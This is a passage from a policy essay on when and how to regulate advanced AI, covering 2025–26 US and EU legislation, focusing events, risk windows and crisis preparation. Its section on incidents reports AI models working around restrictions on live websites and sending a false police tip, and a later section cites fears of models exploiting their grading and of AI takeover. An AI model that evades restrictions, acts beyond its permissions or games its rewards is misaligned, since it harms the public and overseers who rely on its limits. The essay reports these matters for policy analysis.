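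Later legislation makes Leicht's criticism of the timing look weaker. In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York followed in December with the RAISE Act. The failed bill probably did some of the "softening up" that Kingdon described. Leicht also concedes that his advice depends on AI's dangers growing gradually enough to give people a clear warning before a catastrophe.

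### The retreat of 2025 and 2026

President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office in January 2025. The next summit, in Paris that February, dropped "safety" from its title, and the American and British governments declined to sign its declaration. Both countries also removed "safety" from their institutes' names. Many governments had seemed to see ChatGPT as a warning in 2023, but they now seemed more concerned with competing in AI. According to CSIS, international meetings had turned towards investment, national independence and the adoption of AI.

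The EU kept its AI Act but delayed much of it. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments known as the digital omnibus, which became law as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). According to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement on the final vote by member governments, the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into products such as toys and lifts moved to August 2028. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original August 2026 deadline.

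The European Union says in the preamble that technical standards and national enforcement bodies were late, which made compliance harder than expected. The governments' statement puts more weight on competitiveness. Both explanations are plausible, since companies lacked standards to follow and the delay was also part of a wider campaign to cut business regulation.

The amendments to the EU AI Act left in place the duties for general-purpose models, which include the most capable ones, according to *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe. Those duties had applied since August 2025.

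Colorado retreated further. In May 2024 it passed a law against discrimination by AI systems that help decide matters such as hiring and lending. Legislators postponed the law once and then, as Gaikwad and colleagues record, replaced it in May 2026, before its main duties took effect.

Opponents of state rules also tried to get Congress to override them, which is called preemption. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 to 1. A later attempt to add preemption to the annual defence bill also failed (Leicht, 2026, *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*). Trump then signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025, but even many of its supporters regarded it as a stopgap until Congress acted. A dispute over preemption had also helped to defeat the recombinant DNA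 bills in 1978.

At the end of 2025, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2025) listed just one enacted federal law on AI, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which covers intimate images posted without consent. Congress had also added some provisions on military AI to the defence bill.

### Attention returns in 2026

In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find thousands of security flaws in widely used software. Like ChatGPT, it demonstrated what AI could do, but the danger was much easier to see. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) describes a remarkable shift in attitudes, above all among Trump administration officials who had spent months dismissing AI's national security risks. *AI risks are here* (Bracy 2026) reports that Trump soon signed an executive order on the cybersecurity risks of the most advanced models.

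On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Bullock thought it was the best federal plan so far for AI safety, but that the harm from its preemption clause would outweigh the good in the rest. Seven weeks later, the two representatives introduced the core of the draft as the FRONTIER Act. That bill would require risk assessments, independent audits and reports of serious incidents, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

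*Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the LessWrong forum, points out that seven weeks is fast for Congress. The next step was much slower. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. Jones and colleagues' account of friction would predict this delay.

In September several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that their companies' products could threaten human survival. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) describes how the warnings revived older bills. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal demanded a vote on their plan for federal testing, citing swarms of AI agents that had hacked public websites. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that other senators were drafting a bill that would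 let the government block unsafe models but also override state laws.

The people who controlled the timetable were not persuaded. House Speaker Mike Johnson said AI companies could regulate themselves, and Trump called the idea that AI might destroy humanity a "hoax". Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found that many legislators were concerned but no bill had enough support to pass. The House then left for a six-week election recess. In Kingdon's terms, the problem was recognised and proposals to deal with it existed, but the politics stream was not ready.

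Companies also promoted their own proposals. In October the press published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that the bill was weaker than the FRONTIER Act and that passing it could "slam" the policy window shut, because legislators might regard the matter as settled.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three major proposals that Congress had by 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

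| Proposal | What sets it apart | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | No binding federal safety standards | Introduced in July, since revised |
| MONITOR Act | Developers need approval before they release an advanced model | Introduced in the Senate |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies; liability for models' unintended actions; possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft |

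None of them was law, but their terms had changed since the summer, and none would now override stronger state laws. A White House body called the SI Force had also given developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would largely put the administration's existing approach into law. A president can issue an executive order quickly, but a later president can revoke it just as quickly, as Trump did with Biden's.

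### Were the AI incidents focusing events?

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, disclosing that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July one model had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune and the Business Times.

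These incidents meet only part of Birkland's definition of a focusing event.

| Part of the definition | Anthropic's disclosure |
|---|---|
| Sudden | The announcement was, but at least one incident was months old |
| Relatively rare | Yes |
| Harm, or a sign of greater possible harm | Little harm, but clear evidence that a model might evade restrictions on live websites |
| Concentrated in a place or community | Mostly not |
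| Public and officials learn at the same time | Roughly, but the company learned first and could prepare its account |

The disclosure led Anthropic to suspend live internet access for its internal evaluations, and newspapers covered the Philadelphia case widely enough for the police to respond. The disclosure's effect on legislation is much harder to establish. Legislators were already citing rogue agents in September, and the FRONTIER Act dated from July. Three representatives published an outline of what became the SAFE AI Act on 19 November, six weeks after the disclosure but also two weeks after the elections (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The bill's liability clause would cover this kind of incident, so the disclosure may have influenced the details, but there is no good evidence that it put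 the issue on the agenda.

A different incident had a clearer effect on the law. Around the start of 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualised images of real women and children, many of which appeared on the social network X. The harm was obvious and had identifiable victims, and officials could see it as soon as the public did. European legislators were already amending the AI Act, so they could add a ban on AI systems that produce such images without consent. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* links the ban to the Grok scandal and reports that Parliament adopted the amendments in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The same amendments postponed the high-risk rules. The ban is due to apply from December 2026.

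### Children, jobs and cyberattacks

The Grok ban shows one way present harms can compete with catastrophic risk, which has no victims yet. At an industry conference that Bracy describes, experts named cyberattacks, harm to children and failures of critical infrastructure as shocks that might lead to more AI regulation. Gill Whitehead, an Oxford policy fellow, said society had a "very low tolerance for harm to children". Andrew Strait of Britain's AI Security Institute added that such harm may be even harder to trace than it was with social media, because a child's conversation with a chatbot is usually private.

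Child safety already has strong support in Congress. Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* reports that a House subcommittee advanced more than a dozen bills on online harms to children in one month, some covering AI chatbots. Leicht expected supporters of preemption to attach it to one of these bills, because few members want to vote against protecting children.

Concern about jobs has had less influence on legislation so far. The Great American AI Act would have required companies to disclose mass layoffs related to AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Parinandi thinks job loss will become a more prominent issue as AI threatens professional workers, who have more political influence than the factory workers displaced by earlier automation.

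Government work on cyberattacks competes less directly with preparing for a catastrophe, because testing models for hacking ability requires much of the same staff and access as testing them for other dangerous abilities. Rules for children's chatbots, such as age checks, contribute much less to that preparation.

Leicht therefore advises safety campaigners to connect their proposals to popular concerns. For example, a child-safety bill could require tests for deception and flattery in chatbots, which might also help researchers detect more dangerous behaviour. But negotiators might keep the popular part and drop the rest. Leicht expects any compromise to be messy and worries that legislators will care more about passing a bill than about what it does.

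### How long is the risk window?

The main disagreement is over how much time is left. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who pioneered methods of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported. He fears that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to exploit the grading.

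The same month, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the increase to AI's help with the research. If that pace continued, an ability that seemed ten years away at the old rate would arrive in five. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. Legislators therefore have to judge the length of the risk window without some of the best information about it.

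Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect a much slower transformation. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products. Adoption is slow because organisations have to change how they work, and it is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Factories took about forty years to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign buildings and production lines around it. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a 2024 survey in which about 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, although it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. That share has almost certainly risen since.

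METR's findings don't refute this argument, because they concern what models can do, not how widely people use them. The disagreement is mainly about whether AI must spread through the economy before it can do its worst damage. Unemployment and dependence on AI probably require wide adoption, but a takeover of the kind Christiano fears might begin with a few models inside the company that built them. The agents that intruded on websites in 2026 did not need their targets to adopt AI, which supports his side, although the damage in the cases Anthropic disclosed was small. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that companies and governments can restrict what a model has access to, however capable it is. That reply depends on the restrictions holding, and Anthropic's disclosure was largely about models that worked around them.

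The two views have different consequences for legislation. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it passed. Congress would have to pass it by about May 2028 for them to apply within Christiano's three years, which end in November 2029. Leicht expects a policy window in early 2027 that will close once candidates begin campaigning for the presidential primaries, around the end of that year. On these dates, Congress has one good opportunity to pass the Act. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, it will have many more, and a hasty law could do lasting harm. They worry especially that strict licensing would concentrate power in a few companies, and they would rather make society more resilient to whatever goes wrong.

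### The five dates

| | General-purpose models (EU) | Advanced models (US, federal) |
|---|---|---|
| First credible warning | Disputed: 2014 or 2023 | The same |
| Entry on the government agenda | Late 2021 | 2023; AI in general from 2016 |
| First binding rule | June 2024 | None from Congress; disputed whether Biden's order of October 2023 counts |
| Rule in force | August 2025 | None from Congress |
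| Entrenchment | Disputed: already under way, or decades off | The same |

The warning about AI could be dated to 2014, when Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the danger of uncontrollable AI to a wide public, though his argument was theoretical. It could also be dated to May 2023, when the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who were building the technology, signed a statement that AI posed a risk of extinction. A sceptic might accept neither date. ChatGPT alone had more than 800 million weekly users by October 2025, which suggests that AI is becoming entrenched early, although Narayanan and Kapoor would say that most organisations have yet to rebuild their work around it. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply 32 months after ChatGPT's release. California's SB 53 took effect five months later, in January 2026, so American developers already had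 a binding state law to follow while Congress debated a federal one.

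## What preparation helps when there are only a few years to act?

Whether Congress gets one good chance to regulate advanced AI or several, officials can do much of the work before a policy window opens. They can set up an expert body, draft a law, or agree on the evidence that would trigger it. Preparation matters because governments in a crisis mostly turn to institutions they already have.

### Three crises

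*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski et al., 2026), a paper from the London institute Chatham House, argues that binding global rules for AI are close to impossible at present and that it may take a crisis to change this. The researchers used interviews and published material to compare three earlier crises and see what makes lasting reform more likely.

The Chatham House paper concludes that the financial crisis of 2007–08 "primarily empowered institutions that already existed". Central banks and finance ministries lent to banks, guaranteed their debts and bailed some of them out. The G20 group of large economies became the main forum for coordination, and an existing committee of regulators became the Financial Stability Board. New rules followed, including the Dodd-Frank Act in the United States and Basel III, an international standard for how much capital banks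 must hold.

WannaCry was malicious software that locked people's files and demanded a ransom. In May 2017 it infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, and it cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, then seven months old, coordinated the response with private companies, and an independent researcher stopped the spread by buying a domain name. Britain strengthened its central cyber response afterwards, but little changed internationally because no institution had jurisdiction.

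COVID-19 was far more damaging, but the World Health Organization could not enforce anything, and governments followed their own policies while arguing about where the virus came from.

Wilkinson and colleagues infer that lasting reform is most likely when nobody can deny the problem, all the major powers suffer about equally, people already trust the experts in that field, and an institution exists to coordinate the response. Their three cases are too few to establish these four conditions. By their account, the financial crisis met all four and COVID-19 failed several, so comparing the two can't show which conditions mattered. They chose the cases for variety and describe the paper as "not a comprehensive crisis audit".

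Some of the conditions are also hard to judge without knowing the outcome. In 2019 the World Health Organization seemed able to coordinate a pandemic response, and its weakness became obvious largely because the response failed. The financial crisis did not harm everyone equally, since Canada's and Australia's big banks survived it.

The finding that existing institutions gain power in a crisis has better support, because it also fits the role of the International Atomic Energy Agency after Chernobyl. But it does not show whether they use that power well. The financial regulators who gained authority after 2008 had failed to prevent the crisis, and poorer countries had little say in the new rules.

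### Preparing institutions and laws

A legislature can save time by giving a standing expert body a broad task and letting it write the detailed rules. In 1932, Congress gave the US Federal Reserve the power to make emergency loans to borrowers other than ordinary banks. The Fed had not used this power since the Depression, but in March 2008 it was able to support the investment bank Bear Stearns within days. But expert bodies are less accountable to voters. Many Americans objected to unelected officials rescuing Wall Street firms, and Congress narrowed the power in 2010. An expert body also needs information, and in AI the companies hold most of it. The Chatham House paper recommends giving national AI safety institutes a formal role in crises, with enough money and political backing to carry it out.

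Governments can also keep a draft law ready. In 2016 Britain rehearsed for a severe flu pandemic in Exercise Cygnus. Hancock (2020), the health secretary, told Parliament that the exercise led officials to draft a Pandemic Influenza Bill, which became the basis of the Coronavirus Act. A version published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, the *Pandemic Influenza (Emergency) Bill* (2020), is dated 21 January 2020, ten days before Britain confirmed its first cases, and still has a blank for the minister's name. The government introduced the Coronavirus Bill on 19 March and it became law six days later, according to the Health Foundation's *Coronavirus Act 2020*.

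Officials had originally drafted Britain's Covid-19 law for a different disease. Exercise Cygnus, which led to the draft, had not covered how to stop a virus from spreading widely, and much of the law dealt with the consequences of an outbreak, with provisions on sick pay, food supplies and the handling of the dead (HSF Kramer, 2020). Ministers imposed lockdowns under a public health act from 1984. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Report* later found that Britain had "prepared for the wrong pandemic" and had no system of testing and contact tracing that it could expand quickly.

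One way to prepare is to draft treaties in modules, so that negotiators can pick the parts that fit the crisis. Chatham House recommends this for AI treaties, with the core obligations agreed beforehand. It cites the 2016 amendment on HFCs, the greenhouse gases that replaced CFCs, as a case where having a draft saved time. An American-led text was ready years before governments would accept it.

A threshold can trigger duties without a new political decision. After 2008, bank regulators began to score the largest banks on factors such as size, links with other banks and how hard they would be to replace. A bank whose score passes a set level must hold extra capital, plan for its own failure and accept closer supervision. Regulators do not have to win an argument about each bank during a boom, when caution is unpopular. But banks can lower their scores without reducing the risk they pose.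 Economists at the European Central Bank have found signs that banks shrink some activities at the end of the year, when regulators measure them.

Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, note that the main AI frameworks allow for changes but don't specify what evidence should prompt them. They think this may be an advantage, because nobody can list every contingency in advance. But discretion also lets officials put off unpopular decisions, which an automatic trigger would make harder.

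### Pauses, expiry dates and soft law

A temporary moratorium can apply either to a technology or to the rules for it. When biologists paused some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974, they gained time to agree on precautions before the technique spread. In *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, written for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, Thierer (2025) proposes that Congress stop federal, state and local governments from adopting certain new AI rules for a fixed period. Existing laws would still apply, and policymakers could use the time to find out which problems need new ones.

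His precedents show how a temporary measure can last. In 1998 Congress barred new taxes on internet access for three years, then kept renewing the ban until it made it permanent in 2016. A 2004 law limited federal safety rules for passengers on commercial spaceflights until 2012, and the limit now runs to 2028. Regulators can act before then, but usually only against a design that has already killed or seriously injured someone, or nearly did. A moratorium on rules also reduces the time left to act, because the technology becomes more entrenched while the rules are delayed, whereas a moratorium on the technology delays that entrenchment.

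A sunset clause ends a law on a fixed date unless legislators renew it, and a review clause requires them to reconsider it. Either can make people more willing to accept a rule before the evidence is complete. The Coronavirus Act had a two-year limit and a vote every six months on whether to keep its temporary powers, which MPs renewed each time. According to the New Law Journal's *MPs give verdict on Covid laws* (2022), a Commons committee later criticised these votes as "take it or leave it" because MPs could not reject one power and keep the rest. The Montreal Protocol's adjustable schedule avoided this problem by letting governments change the size of each cut.

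Frequent reviews also have a drawback. Schiff (2026), in *Future Trends in Global AI Governance*, observes that companies want clear, stable definitions so they know what they must comply with, but that stable rules can become obsolete. For a fast-moving technology, it may be better to review the rules after a specified event, such as a model passing a test for dangerous capabilities, than after a fixed number of years.

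Soft law can also gain legal force later, as the NIH guidelines did when Cambridge wrote them into an ordinance. Similarly, each government has to put Basel III into its own law, because the committee that agreed the standard cannot bind any country. Specialists can therefore settle the technical details before legislators take up the subject, but passing those laws can be slow. Regulators agreed the final part of Basel III in December 2017, but the EU applied most of it from January 2025, and Britain put off its own version until 2027. A voluntary standard can also remove the pressure for a binding one, as the limit on lead in petrol did in 1926.

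### An example of when to act

Suppose officials must decide whether to regulate a new product that might be dangerous. A needless rule costs 10 and acting too late costs 100. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real. If officials act now, they waste 10 only if the product is safe, so the expected cost is 10(1 − *p*). If they don't act, the expected cost is 100*p*. Acting now is better when

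10(1 − *p*) < 100*p*, or *p* > 10/110 = 1/11,

which is about 9 per cent. Officials can therefore think that a product is probably safe and still be right to regulate it.

The answer depends on the costs, which are usually what people disagree about. If a needless rule cost 100 and late action cost 10, officials would need to be 91 per cent sure that the rule was needed before adopting it. The answer also depends on how well the rule works: with the original costs, the threshold would rise from 9 to 17 per cent if the rule prevented only half the harm.

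Now suppose that a three-year study would show the officials for certain whether the product is dangerous, and that a rule takes two years to make. With a thirty-year risk window, they can wait for the study and still have a rule in force by year five. Say the three extra years of harm cost 2 if the danger is real. Waiting then has an expected cost of 2*p*. Acting at once is better only if *p* is above 10/12, or 83 per cent, so a long risk window strongly favours waiting for evidence.

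A shorter one takes that choice away.

| Risk window | Latest time to start making the rule | What officials know by then |
|---|---|---|
| 30 years | Year 28 | The study's result, for 25 years |
| 4 years | Year 2 | Whatever the unfinished study has found |
| 2 years | Today | Only what they know already |

If making a rule takes as long as the risk window or longer, officials who wait for more evidence are in effect deciding not to regulate in time. The 9 per cent threshold applies here too.

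Preparation can restore the option of waiting for evidence before regulating. Suppose that drafting the law in advance costs 1 and cuts the remaining work from two years to six months. With a four-year risk window, officials can then wait for the study and still have the rule in force after three and a half years. If the danger is 30 per cent likely, the expected cost is 7 for acting now, 30 for waiting without a draft, and 1.6 for drafting first and then waiting. People who want evidence before regulating therefore have at least as much reason to support a draft as those who want a rule immediately.

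Research may not produce a clear answer, and legislators may ignore one when it does. More than a decade of studies, for example, has not settled whether social media harms teenagers.

### Can regulation wait like an investment?

Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, makes a case similar to Thierer's using the financial concept of a "real option", a company's right, but not its obligation, to make an investment later. For example, a firm that is unsure about demand might buy land for a factory but wait to build. Rinehart argues that regulators have the same kind of option and that making a rule now uses it up, so the rule's benefits must outweigh the value of being able to decide later with better information.

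In 2018 the Technology Liberation Front, a technology policy blog, compared regulation to investment using three conditions from the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck: the decision is hard to reverse, its payoff is uncertain, and it can be postponed. Regulation often meets the first two. Whether it meets the third depends on the length of the risk window, because regulators can wait only while a new rule would still come in time. While they wait, the industry can also grow strong enough to block the rule. A company that waits too long to invest loses its own money, but much of the harm from a regulator's delay falls on other people.

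Rinehart anticipates the objection that AI is moving too fast to wait. He replies that more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents already bear on AI, and that agencies can use consumer protection and product recall powers. This reply is partly convincing, since federal agencies restricted CFC sprays without a new law about ozone. But before 1970, no federal agency had the authority to limit leaded petrol. For existential risks, Rinehart thinks detecting the danger is more important than preventing it, but detection is useful only if there is time to respond.

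Kolt and colleagues answer the argument for waiting more directly. When a harm spreads from one system to another, delay can multiply the damage, while the burdens of an early precaution usually just add up. They compare this to an epidemic, in which a lockdown is most effective at the start, when officials know least. They limit the argument to risks that spread quickly through connected systems, so it gives little reason to rush a rule about, for example, a program that sorts job applications in a single firm, whose mistakes do not multiply this way.

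Thierer's other main concern is that early rules protect large companies, because they can afford lawyers and start-ups often cannot. He counted more than 900 AI bills in the American states by the end of March 2025, many with conflicting definitions. Europe's privacy law provides good evidence that rules can protect large companies. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites used about 15 per cent fewer outside technology suppliers just after the General Data Protection Regulation took effect in 2018, and the market for those suppliers became about 17 per cent more concentrated. Legislators can reduce the problem by exempting small firms, as the EU did with the strictest duties in its Digital Services Act. Exemptions work less well if a small firm can build something as dangerous as a large one can.

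### Wrong threats and hasty laws

People can also prepare for the wrong danger. In *Against Wake-Up Calls*, Leicht recalls the Maginot Line, the fortifications France built along its border as Germany grew more threatening in the 1930s. German forces went around them in 1940. Leicht fears that AI campaigners who expect a shock to win support for their policies could make a similar mistake.

He gives several reasons why a shock might not help. Safeguards may stop amateurs from misusing AI, so the first visible attack could come from a well-resourced group and be very large. Near misses seldom make the news. Investigators may discover AI's part in a cyberattack or an epidemic only after public attention has moved on. The first incident to reach the headlines might also involve a lesser problem, such as faked videos, and legislators would then base their opinions of AI on it.

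Events in 2026 support some of this. The clearest case of an AI incident changing the law was Europe's ban on systems that make sexualised images without consent, which has little to do with catastrophic risk. But Anthropic's Mythos model changed minds in Washington before it caused a disaster, so politicians sometimes respond to a danger before it materialises. Leicht's claim that only the first shock will have much effect also seems too strong, since California passed an AI safety law a year after its governor vetoed another. His advice to get better at quickly identifying AI's role in an incident is still useful, as is his advice to form alliances with unions and other groups that might lead the debate if the first shock concerns jobs or privacy.

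A government that acts quickly may write a bad law. Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act in four sitting days, and the Commons took only one. In *Coronavirus Legislative Responses in the UK*, Moosavian, Walker and Blick call the Act's contents "shabbily drafted" and point out that Britain already had general emergency legislation. A UK parliamentary committee suggests that ministers could have used that legislation, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, as a stopgap while Parliament examined the new bill properly. But Jeff King, a law professor who had advised a House of Lords committee on the bill, said in evidence to MPs that the Coronavirus Act had been necessary to supplement existing public health powers.

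During the COVID-19 pandemic, UK ministers made most of the rules that restricted people's lives by regulation, often without Parliament's prior approval. The Law Gazette reports that a Lords committee linked confusion about the new laws to wrongful criminal charges. Hallett (2025), who chairs the COVID-19 inquiry, found in her second report, *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, that advisers who knew little about government could turn an idea into law with hardly any scrutiny.

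These are good reasons not to improvise, but they count less against preparing early. If ministers had published their flu bill before the pandemic, MPs could have debated it in a quiet year and asked whether it suited other diseases. Instead, the draft saved the government time, but Parliament had only four days to consider the legislation.
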